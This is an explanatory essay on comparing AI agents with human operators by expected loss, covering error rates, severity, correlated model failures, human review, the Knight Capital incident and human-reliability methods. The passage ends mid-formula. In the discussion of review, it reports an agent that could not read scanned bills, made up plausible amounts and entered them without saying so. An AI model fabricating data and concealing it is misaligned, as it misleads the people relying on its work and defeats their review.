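# Comparing the Risk of AI Systems and Human Operators by Expected Loss

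## Risk, competence and the two kinds of operator

Comparing the risk of an AI system with that of a person requires asking how often each errs and how much harm those errors do. Suppose a firm must choose between a clerk and a software agent to handle its customers' refund requests. The agent is a program built on a language model that reads the customers' messages and acts on the firm's accounts by itself. The clerk makes small mistakes fairly often, typically refunding a few dollars too much. The agent errs much less often, but once in a long while it refunds a whole day's orders or wipes the customer records. The firm cannot tell from the error rates alone which of the two will cost it more.

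*Error probability* is the chance that an operator errs on one task, here one refund request. *Severity* is the size of the harm when an error causes harm, which the firm would count in dollars and a hospital perhaps in injuries. Many errors, such as a misspelt name in a reply, cause no harm. *Exposure* is the amount of work over which one counts the harm. Without it, error counts can mislead. If the clerk made twenty mistakes in five hundred requests last month and the agent made forty in fifty thousand, the agent made more mistakes but had a much lower error rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that exposure for an AI system may mean miles, hours of task time or calls to other software, and that records of AI failures rarely include it.

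*Expected loss* combines all of these into the average harm that the firm should expect from a given amount of work. To calculate it, the firm multiplies the probability of each harmful outcome by its size and adds the results. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that multiplying a probability per year by damage in euros gives a result in euros per year. The refund firm might prefer dollars per ten thousand requests. With both operators on one scale, it can also calculate the break-even severity ratio, which is how many times worse the agent's errors can be than the human's before its lower error probability stops being an advantage.

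*Competence* means how well an operator performs a stated task. Evaluators usually measure it as a success rate, which doesn't reflect how severe the failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to success rates for this reason in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, since a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file each count as one failure. The same level of competence can also be more than enough for one job and far too low for another. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, where the listener can guess the garbled words, but not for court transcripts, where the precise wording matters. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) use this pair of cases in *AI Mismatches* to argue that developers should decide what performance a task needs before they build anything.

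*Operating conditions* are the places, times and situations in which a system is allowed to work. The firm might let the agent handle only English-language requests for refunds under $200 on orders less than a month old. Engineers call this an operational envelope, and Pan and colleagues include in it the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on and any hostile behaviour it should withstand. Evidence gathered inside the envelope holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. A fair comparison between the agent and the clerk must also account for the envelope, because if the agent passes every difficult request to the clerk, the clerk's error rate will rise even if the clerk works as well as before.

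The *human benchmark* is the human error or harm rate with which one compares the automated system. Road traffic has a well-known benchmark, but most firms have no comparable figure for their own clerks. In the United States, 39,254 people died in crashes in 2024, or 1.19 for every 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), a research note from the federal road-safety agency. The rate fell again in 2025, to 1.10, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA: Traffic Deaths Declined Significantly in 2025*. Because even a national benchmark changes, a machine that did better than it two years ago may not do so now.

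### Risk as probability and consequence

Mathematicians have calculated expectation values since the seventeenth century, but calling the result "risk" is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces that usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an influential American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, but the word has other common meanings, including the probability that something bad happens. A manager who calls the agent "less risky" may mean only that it errs less often, while a colleague may think the manager means that it loses less money on average.

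Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition of risk that keeps its parts separate by asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and the damage it does, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gave the example of a fire with a probability of 0.01% that causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The damage therefore need not be a single quantity. A runaway refund agent could both lose the firm money and violate its customers' privacy, and someone has to decide whether and how to put both on one scale.

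Kaplan and Garrick called it "misleading" to define risk as probability times consequence. For a single scenario, the definition equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever their products are equal. For many scenarios, it reduces the risk to an average. They preferred to draw a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The clerk's curve would start high and drop quickly, since some loss is nearly certain in any month and a loss of more than a few hundred dollars is nearly impossible. The agent's curve would start low and stretch a long way to the right. They wrote that when two curves differ in shape, one cannot readily say which risk is bigger. Assigning a value to each level of damage and averaging gives an answer, but with "a great loss of information".

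They also asked for a family of curves, to show how sure the analyst is of the probabilities, and for a residual category of scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Both matter for the refund firm, which may have years of records about clerks but only a few weeks about the agent. The scenario that ruins the firm could well be one that its managers never listed.

How much this objection weakens expected loss as a tool depends on who bears the loss. A retailer that processes millions of refunds and holds large reserves will, over the years, pay close to the average, so it should care about the average. A small shop that would go bankrupt on its first bad day won't survive long enough for its losses to average out. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes roughly this distinction. She calls the expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition of risk, informative for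 a decision maker who looks at average losses but inadequate for a risk-averse one, who gives more weight to the extremes. She also insists that the extremes belong in the computation even when their probabilities look small. This applies to the large retailer too, because leaving out rare disasters makes the average itself wrong.

People who evaluate AI agents still use the product of probability and severity, despite the criticism. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score from the probability that an agent violates a rule multiplied by the average severity of its violations. They cite Kaplan and Garrick for the formula, although Kaplan and Garrick had warned against it. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because severe harm occurs in the *tail*, the rare outcomes of very high severity, and an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the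 time would look fine on average. Pan and colleagues use the same product and similarly caution that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. The severity scale in the safety score is also a problem. It assigns 0.25 to a minor violation, 0.5 to a medium one and 1.0 to a serious one, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. In dollars, a deleted database could cost many thousands of times as much as a refund that is slightly too large.

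### Why people and machines err differently

The example assumes that the clerk makes small, frequent errors and the agent makes large, rare ones, but real operators may show the reverse. Some evidence on agents is consistent with the example. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service for an airline, where the agents could issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models broke rules least often. But the tests used only 26 tasks and included no human agents for comparison, so they don't show how a firm's own clerks would have performed.

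Human and AI operators do differ, fairly reliably, in where their errors come from. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, vary with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have learned to work around these patterns, for example by rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments. Language models, they argue, err at seemingly random points and with full confidence, which leaves a supervisor with few clues about where to look. They concede some resemblances, such as that a small change of wording can alter both a model's answer and the result of an opinion poll. Part of the contrast has since weakened. Rabanser and colleagues found that the stated confidence of recent models matches their actual success rate noticeably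 better than before. The models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures had improved on the airline tasks but not on a broader test of general assistance.

Radiologists' errors show the effect of fatigue. They occur on average about nine hours into a shift and peak between the tenth and twelfth hours, according to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review of such studies. The effect on serious errors can be small. The rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. The effect is also not inevitable. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that caps shifts at 12 hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 after it. Supervisors there corrected night reports no more often than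 day reports, but the night staff also had fewer reports to read per hour, so the rest schedule may not be the only reason. Distraction is another risk, and NHTSA counts 3,208 deaths in 2024 in crashes involving distracted drivers.

People also differ a great deal from one another. *Identifying high-risk commercial truck drivers using a naturalistic approach* (2011), an American study, followed 200 drivers in their everyday work and grouped them by their rate of safety-critical events per mile. The high-risk group drove 7.1% of the miles and had 50.3% of the events, so its rate per mile was about thirteen times that of the other drivers. Sorting drivers by the same events used to compare them exaggerates the gap, because a few unlucky drivers land in the high-risk group by chance, but luck alone is unlikely to produce a factor of thirteen.

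Copies of one AI model hardly vary in this way. Ten clerks have different habits, so one may get right what another misreads, but ten copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with copies of a small language model that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, on a scale where 0 means that one copy's mistake carries no information about another's and 1 means that they always fail together. The effective number of independent forecasters among N copies is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. For ten copies this is about 1.4, and adding more barely helps because the number cannot exceed 1/ρ. The market of ten did slightly worse (67.6% correct) than one copy working alone (70.2%).

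Buying models from several suppliers may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Part of this correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so two cautious, independent forecasters will still be wrong in the same direction whenever events surprise them both. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the related doubt that, if some questions are harder, models will fail on them together without any deeper dependence. Begin and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.40, between small models of different families. The safest conclusion is that copies of one model share many failures and that models from different makers share some, though how many depends on the measure.

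Speed increases the loss from a *shared failure*, a single fault that affects many copies at once. A clerk who misunderstands a new refund policy might get thirty requests wrong before a supervisor notices. An agent could get thousands wrong in one afternoon, and these small errors could add up to a large loss like the one in the opening example.

Unfamiliar inputs are the other weak point. A machine may rely on surface features of its usual cases, so its performance may drop when someone paraphrases a request, or drift as users, policies or documents change. Pan and colleagues list both among the standard failures of AI systems. A clerk who gets a strange request can ask someone about it. Software can do the equivalent only if its developers have built in a way to stop and hand over the case, and if it does so at the right moments.

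### Three comparisons

The question "Is the machine safer than a human?" can mean several things, and disputes about it often continue because each side compares the machine with a different human.

Some people compare machines with the average human operator. This is the right comparison for estimating how total harm would change if machines took over all the work. The average includes exhausted and distracted operators, as well as the truck drivers who had half of the events in a fourteenth of the miles. Deaths per mile is a benchmark of this kind for driving.

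Others mean a careful and skilled human, which is also the standard that some laws set for automated driving. The two benchmarks can differ widely. In the truck data, the drivers outside the risky group had events at a little over half the average rate. A machine with an event rate a quarter below the average would reduce total events if it replaced all 200 drivers, but it would be worse than the drivers who covered 93% of the miles. Which comparison matters depends on whom the machine would replace. A firm that plans to replace its best clerk, for example, should compare the machine with that clerk rather than with the department average.

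The remaining comparison is between a machine working alone and a human and machine working together. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. The refund firm could let the agent settle refunds of up to $200 and send larger ones to the clerk, who would then be checking the cases where errors cost the most.

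Pairing a human with an AI system creates its own failures. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, though no single component appears to have failed. Multiplying the two error probabilities can make the pair look safer than it is, because their errors may share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves that each fail one time in a thousand. If they all stand in the same hall, a fire there could disable all three, so the chance that they fail together is higher than one in a billion. Similarly, a clerk who approves refunds from the agent's own summary of each case cannot see what the agent left out.

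## How expected loss is calculated and compared

Insurers calculate an expected loss whenever they set a price. In their textbook, Werner and Modlin take a company with 2,000,000 units of exposure (one unit might be one house insured for one year) that receives 100,000 claims totaling $300 million. Claims arise on 5% of the units and cost $3,000 each on average, so the average loss is 5% × $3,000 = $150 per unit. The company must charge about that much to cover its losses, before expenses and profit. Werner and Modlin stress that insurers must base prices on estimates of future costs, so actuaries adjust past losses for inflation, new laws and changes in the mix of customers. A firm comparing a machine with a human needs similar adjustments, because the software may have changed since it made the errors on record.

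For an operator that makes decisions, the formula is:

expected loss = exposure × error probability × average severity

For a single decision the exposure is 1, so the expected loss is the error probability times the average severity.

At a hypothetical company, a human who approves suppliers' invoices for payment makes one error in every 100 decisions, at an average cost of $1,000 an error, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 a decision. A machine makes one error in every 1,000 decisions, at an average cost of $20,000, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $20,000 = $20 a decision. The machine's expected loss is twice the human's, even though it makes a tenth as many errors.

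The break-even severity ratio follows from setting the two expected losses side by side. The machine has the lower expected loss when

machine's error probability × machine's severity < human's error probability × human's severity

Dividing both sides by the machine's error probability and the human's severity gives

machine's severity / human's severity < human's error probability / machine's error probability

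The break-even ratio is the human's error rate divided by the machine's, here 0.01 / 0.001 = 10. The machine's errors cost 20 times as much as the human's, so the machine has the higher expected loss. The expected losses would be equal if each machine error cost $10,000.

The break-even ratio depends only on error probabilities, which firms usually know better than severities. A manager who can't estimate the cost of either operator's mistakes may still be able to judge whether the AI system's mistakes are likely to be more than ten times as bad as the human's.

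The average severity has to be an average over errors, not over invoices. Suppose that an error costs $20,000 on a tenth of the invoices and $1,000 on the rest, and that the machine errs on 1% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 1% × $20,000 + 0.9 × 0.1% × $1,000 = $20.90 per invoice. If the company instead multiplies the overall error rate (0.19%) by the cost of an error on the average invoice ($2,900), it gets only $5.51, because this calculation ignores the machine's higher error rate on the invoices where errors are expensive.

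Banks face the same problem in recessions, when more borrowers default and each default tends to cost more. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines expected loss as the probability of default multiplied by the amount outstanding and by the share of it that the bank will not recover. Where that share rises in recessions, the committee asks banks to use a figure that reflects a recession, since the long-run average would be too low.

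### Errors of different sizes

The average severity can be about $20,000 even if no single error costs close to that. Suppose that 99% of the machine's errors cost $1,000, like the human's, and that 1% cost $2 million, perhaps because the machine pays a whole batch of invoices into a fraudster's account. The average severity is then 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,990, and the expected loss is about $21 a decision. One decision in 100,000 accounts for $20 of this, and all the other errors together account for 99 cents.

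The breakdown shows where the company should focus its effort. Halving the number of ordinary errors would save about 50 cents an invoice. A payment limit that capped the worst losses at $50,000 would cut the expected loss to $1.49, far below the human's $10, without making the machine more accurate.

The comparison is also sensitive to the share of catastrophic errors. The machine's expected loss equals the human's when about one in 220 of the machine's errors costs $2 million. It is twice the human's at one in 100 and lower than the human's at one in 500. A company that has seen only a few dozen of the machine's errors can't tell which of these rates applies.

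The compressed severity scale of Rabanser and colleagues would reverse the ranking, making the machine look nearly ten times safer than the human although it loses twice as much money. If the $1,000 errors count as minor (0.25) and the $2 million errors as serious (1.0), the human's expected severity is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The machine's errors have an average severity of 0.2575, so its expected severity is 0.001 × 0.2575, or about 0.00026.

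*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how severe real models' failures are. Experts compared work by models from OpenAI and other companies with a human professional's work on tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts then graded the cases in which GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, had lost. The most common grade was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% were graded bad or catastrophic, including about 3% graded catastrophic, a class that covered such failures as wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

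These grades don't assign a monetary loss to each failure. If a catastrophic failure caused a hundred times the loss of a bad one, the 3% graded catastrophic would account for more than nine-tenths of the combined loss from the two classes. The experts graded only the model's failures, so the results don't give a severity ratio between the model and the professionals.

### Loss per decision and total loss

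A machine can reduce the expected loss on each decision and still increase the total. Suppose the company limits the machine's payments, which cuts its expected loss to $5 an invoice, half the human's. The human approved 20,000 invoices a year, for an expected loss of $200,000. The machine has spare capacity, so the company starts approving invoices for four other firms of the same size. The machine now handles 100,000 invoices a year, for an expected loss of $500,000. The total rises whenever the volume of work grows by a larger factor than the loss per decision falls, and here the volume grew fivefold while the loss per decision only halved.

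Whether this is a bad result depends on what would have happened to the extra invoices. If the four other firms had human approvers with the same $10 expected loss, the five firms together used to lose $1 million a year and now lose half that, so the total risk has fallen even though the company has taken on more of it. If nobody would otherwise have processed the extra invoices, their expected loss adds to the total, and the company should weigh it against the value of the work. Loss per decision is therefore the right measure when a machine takes over existing work, but total loss should be used when the machine makes new work possible.

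A fixed budget pays for many more tasks when AI agents do them, which can raise total loss. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same office tasks, such as data analysis and slide design. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model behind it, so the price of one human task would buy 10 to 26 agent tasks. Agents also took about 88% less time. But their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, so a firm that spent the same budget on these agents would have had far more failures. Newer models fail less often, but total loss on a fixed budget would stay the same only if the expected loss per task fell by the same proportion as the price.

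Once a firm has paid for an AI system, it also has a financial reason to find more work for it, which increases the firm's exposure. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) point out in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that the cost of developing a system is fixed, so the development cost per use falls as the organisation uses the system more.

### Operating costs and benefits

The operator with the higher expected loss may still be the better choice if it costs less to run. If the human costs $15 an invoice in wages and $10 in expected loss, and the machine costs $0.50 to run and $20 in expected loss, the totals are $25 for the human and $20.50 for the machine. The company saves $4.50 an invoice by choosing the machine. If wages were only $5 an invoice, the human would be cheaper, at $15. The machine is cheaper overall when it saves more than $10 an invoice in operating cost, because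 its expected loss is $10 higher.

Benefits enter the sum in the same way. They cancel out if both operators produce the same thing, such as approved invoices. If the machine works faster and so earns early-payment discounts worth $2 an invoice, the company can subtract that amount from the machine's cost.

Banerjee and colleagues turn this comparison into a general rule. Moving a task from a human to an AI system lowers cost only if the AI system's operating cost plus its weighted risk is less than the same sum for the human. They count errors, absence and staff turnover as human risks, and unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation as AI risks. The weight reflects how much the organisation dislikes risk, and it can change which option is better. If the organisation counts every dollar of expected loss as two dollars, the human costs $15 + $20 = $35 and the AI system $0.50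 + $40 = $40.50, so the human is the better choice. The two cost the same at a weight of 1.45.

For a single task with no other constraints, the rule assigns all the work to whichever operator is cheaper. Splitting the work makes sense when the tasks differ, for instance if the machine is cheaper on small invoices and the human on large ones. Banerjee and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and don't estimate any of the costs. The rule counts only the costs that fall on the organisation. If a supplier or customer bears part of the loss from an error, the firm may choose a machine that saves it money but raises the total cost to all parties.

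Checking the machine's work can use up most of its price advantage. The professionals in the tests by Patwardhan and colleagues took 404 minutes over an average task, which at typical wages cost $361. GPT-5 did the same task for 1/474 of that, or about 76 cents. But someone had to review the result, at a cost of $86, and graders preferred the model's work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If a professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average cost is

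$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

The 474-fold advantage has shrunk to 1.18-fold. By the same formula, a model must succeed about 24% of the time to cover the cost of reviewing its work. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded 12.5% of the time, so using it this way cost more than not using it. The newer models of 2026 should do better. The calculation is also somewhat biased against the model because it leaves out the cost of reviewing a human's work.

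Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which is a more serious gap. GPT-5 saves about $54 a task, so a single $54,000 mistake that the reviewer missed in every 1,000 tasks would cancel the saving.

### From failure to harm

So far every error in the invoice example has caused a loss, but an error costs little if someone stops the payment in time. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give this step its own term:

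E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system runs at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. The automation level runs from 0 to 1. To set it, Srivastava and Sah score a system on who makes the decision, how hard it is to override and how slowly failures come to light. They take the highest score, reasoning that a single gap is enough to let a failure through.

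If there is no loss without harm, the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure, so the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that the failure leads to harm. They also assume that the level of automation, A, has no effect on how often the system fails, so they write the probability of failure as P(F), without conditioning on A.

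In the invoice example, the machine's expected loss of $20 assumed that every failure leads to harm. If a reviewer stops half of the failures, the expected loss falls to 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $10, the same as the human's. The break-even severity ratio doubles to 20, because only half of the machine's errors now cause harm. If the review costs $3 an invoice, the full comparison is as follows.

| Cost per invoice | Human | Machine alone | Machine with reviewer |
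|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10.00 | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| Operating cost | $15.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Review | none | none | $3.00 |
| Total | $25.00 | $20.50 | $13.50 |

Srivastava and Sah give a similar example of a lender that uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures lead to harm, so the expected loss is $1,275 an application, or $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15% do, and the expected loss falls to $225 an application, or $225,000 a month. Even if the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off. These figures are invented for illustration, and Srivastava and Sah leave measuring real ones to later research.

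The assumptions may overstate the benefit of review. The formula sets harm without a system failure to zero, but reviewers sometimes cause such harm by overturning sound decisions. In the lending example, the system gets 970 applications a month right. If the reviewers wrongly overturned 2% of them, and each such mistake also cost $50,000, the whole gain from review would disappear. A wrongly refused loan probably costs less than that, but the lender would need to know how much less.

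The assumption that automation doesn't affect the failure rate is also doubtful, as Srivastava and Sah acknowledge. A firm may test a system more thoroughly because it will run unsupervised, or less thoroughly because everyone trusts it. Srivastava and Sah also note that an agent taking many actions in a row can compound an error before anyone notices, so automation can make harm more severe as well as more likely.

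They show that if every failed output that is carried out does harm, P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a failed output is carried out. This makes it practical to measure, because a company could estimate it from a log of the payments that its reviewers stopped. The estimate will be too high if many of the errors that get through are harmless. It will also depend on what the failures look like. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer would miss made-up amounts more easily than an error message.

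Srivastava and Sah conclude that firms with highly automated systems spend too much on accuracy and too little on oversight, but the formula alone doesn't show this. Because its terms multiply, reducing failures is most valuable when nearly all failures get through, as they do in a highly automated system. Oversight may still be the better investment if the firm hasn't yet put the cheapest controls in place, but that depends on what the controls cost.

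### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah test their formula on Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm that they say lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The main record of the incident, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), puts the loss at more than $460 million.

In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, the program that splits up customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the function that signaled to the old code that an order was complete, and it never tested the old code again. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on August 1, the old code kept trading after it had filled them.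 While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to them. The router made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had unintentionally sold another $3.15 billion.

The case shows how much the result depends on the unit of exposure, since the loss was about $2.2 million per customer order but only $115 per trade. It also shows that speed can make a loss more severe by turning, in the SEC's words, "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Besides the trading loss, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013), and some other investors traded at worse prices because of the disruption.

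Srivastava and Sah put the incident into their formula as $440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that P(F) was about 0.98 "per deployment event". By that estimate, Knight should have expected a failure of this kind almost every time it installed new software.

This calculation can't be right, because none of its three figures is what the formula requires. The $440 million is a loss that actually happened, but the left-hand side of the formula is an average over all possible outcomes. The $500 million is an estimated maximum, but the formula needs an average severity. The 0.9 is Knight's automation level, which Srivastava and Sah use as if it were the probability that a failure leads to harm. In their lending example, 85% of failures lead to harm in a system with the same automation level. Replacing 0.9 with 0.85 raises the inferred probability of failure to 1.04, which is impossible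 because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping 0.9 but using the SEC's loss figure of $460 million also gives an impossible result, 1.02.

The method would fail even with correct inputs, because a single realised loss is compatible with almost any expected loss. Suppose a bad deployment always costs Knight $440 million. If one deployment in ten is bad, the expected loss is $44 million per deployment, and if one in 10,000 is bad, it is $44,000. A bad deployment loses $440 million in both cases, so we can't infer how often deployments go bad from the size of the loss. We would also need to know how many deployments went well.

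In October 2011, another of Knight's systems generated price quotes from test data by mistake, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. For that loss, the same calculation gives a failure probability of $7.5 million / (0.9 × $500 million), or about 0.017. The calculation would therefore put the chance of failure at about 2% based on this incident and 98% based on the one ten months later.

The invoice machine behaves in much the same way. Its expected loss over a batch of 1,000 decisions is about $21,000, but to lose that amount it would have to make about 21 ordinary errors, which is practically impossible. In about 99 batches out of 100, it makes only ordinary errors, usually two or fewer, and loses around $1 a decision on average. In most of the remaining batches, it makes one catastrophic error and loses about $2,000 a decision. An auditor who looked at a single batch would estimate an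 expected loss about twenty times too low or about a hundred times too high.

Banks can estimate their expected, or average, losses because they have thousands of loans and many years of records, but the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that a bank can't know in advance what it will lose in a particular year. Banks treat the average as a cost of doing business and hold capital against the rare years that are much worse. Even a correct estimate of Knight's expected loss would not have shown whether the firm had enough capital to survive August 1.

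Srivastava and Sah's estimates for two remedies use the faulty 0.98 or the $500 million. They estimate that better oversight, with a halt within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. They model the halt as lowering the probability of harm, but it would mostly reduce the size of the harm, since Knight would already have been trading for five minutes. The firm lost about $10 million per minute during the fault, so at a steady rate, halting after five minutes would have limited the loss to roughly $50 million.

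Breaking the failure into the steps that led to it would give a better estimate of its probability. Paté-Cornell recommends this for events without useful statistics. The analyst estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, using tests, similar systems, expert judgment and near misses, and then multiplies these probabilities. For Knight, the steps might be that a technician misses a server (say one deployment in 50), the missed server holds dangerous code (one in 100), and nobody notices before trading starts (one in two). These made-up figures give one disaster in 10,000 deployments, or an expected loss of $46,000 per deployment.

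Knight had information that could have improved such an estimate. Before the market opened on August 1, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. If a second technician caught nine out of ten missed servers, the expected loss in this example would fall from $46,000 to $4,600 per deployment, so the check would be worth doing if it cost less than $41,400.

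## How a harder environment changes the chance of error

The calculations so far gave each operator a single error probability, as if every invoice were equally hard to approve. But the probability depends on *environmental complexity*, the features of a setting that make errors more likely. These include the number of steps, unfamiliar cases, other people or programs acting at the same time, poor visibility and time pressure. People and machines react differently to these features, so each operator has its own curve of error probability against complexity, and the ranking of operators may change as complexity changes.

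### Errors over many steps

The number of steps is the easiest feature to model. If an operator errs on each step with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing n steps without an error is

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 0.001 a step, an operator has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of finishing 1,000, so most jobs of that length will include at least one error.

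The formula treats every error as permanent, but a bookkeeper whose totals don't match will go back and look for the mistake. If an operator notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.0001 per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps returns to about 90%. Checking one's own work can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate.

The formula also gives every task the same error rate. Suppose instead that the operator never errs on the easier half of the tasks and errs at a rate of 0.002 per step on the other half. The average rate is still 0.001, but the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error is 57%. One error may also cause others. An agent that misreads a supplier's currency will get every later amount on that invoice wrong. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more tasks free of errors and makes the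 affected tasks worse.

A longer task can make each step harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments on two openly available reasoning models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check. The task had two versions, one with twice as many steps as the other, and Zhao compared the models' accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version. The longer version also gave the models longer lists to look things up in, and the lists accounted for the largest part of the drop, about half of it for one model.

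### How stress and time pressure affect people

Engineers have estimated human error probabilities for decades, mostly for nuclear plants. Wen (2023) notes in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study tried to use human error rates, but that the subject drew little attention until the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Engineers call this work *human reliability analysis*. An analyst breaks a job into actions, gives each a base error probability, and adjusts that probability for the conditions.

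Wen lists typical failure probabilities from process industries such as chemical manufacturing. The probability is 0.01 for a trained person under no stress, 0.01 for an automatic control loop, and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm. By these figures, the operator who has to step in when the automation fails is ten times as likely to fail as the automation was.

SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, uses explicit multipliers to adjust the probability of error for working conditions. It starts from a probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions and multiplies the starting probability by a factor for each. High stress doubles the probability, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5. A moderately complex task doubles it, and a highly complex one multiplies it by 5. If the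 time available is barely adequate, the multiplier is 10.

For a diagnosis with all three conditions at their worst of these levels, the product is 0.01 × 5 × 5 × 10 = 2.5, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which b is the base probability and F is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = bF / (b(F − 1) + 1)

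This multiplies the odds of an error by F. With b = 0.01 and F = 250, the probability of an error is 0.72, so an operator who would normally misdiagnose one problem in a hundred would now misdiagnose about 72.

IDHEAS, a newer method from the same commission, is more detailed. Wen counts 20 influencing factors in its database and 555 combinations that each have an error probability. The factors include visibility, noise, staffing, familiarity with the scenario, interruptions and mental fatigue. Some of the data come from operators training in plant simulators.

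The SPAR-H multipliers are much more precise than the evidence for them, which comes largely from older methods and expert judgment. The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 crews in a reactor simulator in Norway, and estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more from one method to another. Fourteen crews are enough to show which actions are hard, but not to check a small probability. If the true chance of an error is 1%, there is an 87% chance that none of the 14 crews will make it. A firm can reasonably expect its clerks' error rates to change in the same direction, and perhaps by the same order of magnitude, but it should measure those rates before relying on a particular multiplier.

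### How AI success falls with task length

Wen notes that researchers usually study human error separately from AI failure, and they measure the two differently. Most measurements of AI agents gauge a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it.

The best-known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

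probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

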